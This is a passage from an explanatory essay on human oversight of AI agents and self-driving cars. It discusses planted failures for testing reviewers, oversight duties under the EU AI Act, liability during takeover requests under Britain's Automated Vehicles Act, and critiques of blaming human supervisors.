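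Planting failures might itself improve supervision, because a reviewer who encounters one every day may catch more real ones. If so, the company would have to keep planting them, because reviewers who did well last year might do worse once failures became rare again. Nobody has yet shown that this works for people who supervise AI agents, and real failures may be harder to spot than the ones testers think of.

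### What the law requires

The main European and British rules cover only some of these conditions. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in some regulated products. Most coding agents would probably fall outside this group. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers only vehicles, but it deals with the handoff in more detail.

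| Condition | EU AI Act | British rules for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| System detects its limits | People must be able to detect anomalies | Government may require the car to recognise its operating conditions |
| Enough time | Not stated | Long enough to prepare and take control, with no figure |
| Safe default | A stop button or similar, which leads to a safe state | Car must deal safely with a person who doesn't respond |
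| Competence | Competence, training and authority | Licensed, fit to drive and awake |
| Limited requests | "Necessary support", but no limit | Not stated |
| Planted failures | Not stated | Not stated |

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the AI, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose suitable people to do this. These controls work only if someone uses them, and Article 14 has no rule for what happens when the system asks a person to take over and nobody responds.

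The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty to raise awareness falls on the provider even though the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. Planted failures would partly solve that problem, since the tester knows the right answer.

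Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since some of the Volvo employees crashed despite taking a class on their car's limits. Laux and Ruschemeier want future technical standards to draw on current research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Two checks can still miss most errors when both people are poor at the task. If each person independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%.

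None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force six days earlier postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have no agreed way to show that their human oversight is effective.

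### Who is liable during a handoff?

British law calls the person in a Level 3 car the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives. They may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. The law calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over the "transition period".

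Suppose this period is ten seconds, and the commuter's car asks her to take over. Her position depends on what happens next:

- If the car breaks a traffic law after four seconds, while it is still driving, she has committed no offence.
- If she takes the wheel after six seconds and hits another car a second later because of something her own car did earlier, she is still protected, unless careless driving on her part contributed.
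- If she never responds and the ten seconds run out, she becomes responsible for how the car drives. She keeps her protection only if the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, as its authorisation requires.

To use the basic protection, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. A few seconds could decide the case, so she would probably depend on the car's records. If she argues instead that the car failed to cope when she didn't respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

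Someone who has just taken over must meet the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Much depends on how a court interprets "in the circumstances". If it compared the commuter with a driver who had been watching the road, she might fail just by braking and swerving as hard as the employees in the BMW simulator did. It would be fairer to compare her with someone who had looked up from a book six seconds earlier.

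Drivers can't rely on these rules yet. Much of the Act still depended on further regulations in July 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its guidance page, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

### Blame without a chance to act

A duty to supervise can make someone responsible for a failure they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in the moral version the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

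The commuter with 20 agents could end up in this position. If she has only 30 seconds to review a harmful payment and approves it, her employer can point to her approval and say that a human was in control.

Green (2022) makes a related objection to policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. An early version of his article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 40 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people cannot provide the oversight they require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let suppliers and government agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

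Defenders of human oversight can reply that this is a reason to write better rules, not to give up on oversight. The British Act protects a driver whose car left them no way to avoid an offence, and requires a company to take responsibility for how each self-driving car drives. Article 14 places its duty on the provider, not the individual overseer. A rule that excused every supervisor would also excuse those who had a real chance to act, such as Uber's safety driver in Tempe, who would have had time to respond if she had been watching the road.

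Involving a person may also be worthwhile even if they catch few errors. Safin and Balta cite a study by Diebel and colleagues (2025) in which people considered decisions less fair when an official had delegated them entirely to AI. But a company shouldn't count someone as a safety measure if they are there to make decisions seem fair.

Green also accepts some human oversight. He proposes that an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system, which is also the one able to hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

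A similar rule could protect people who supervise AI agents. Before an employer could blame the commuter for the payment, it would have to show that she had the time and training to judge it, and that people in her job catch such payments when testers plant them.
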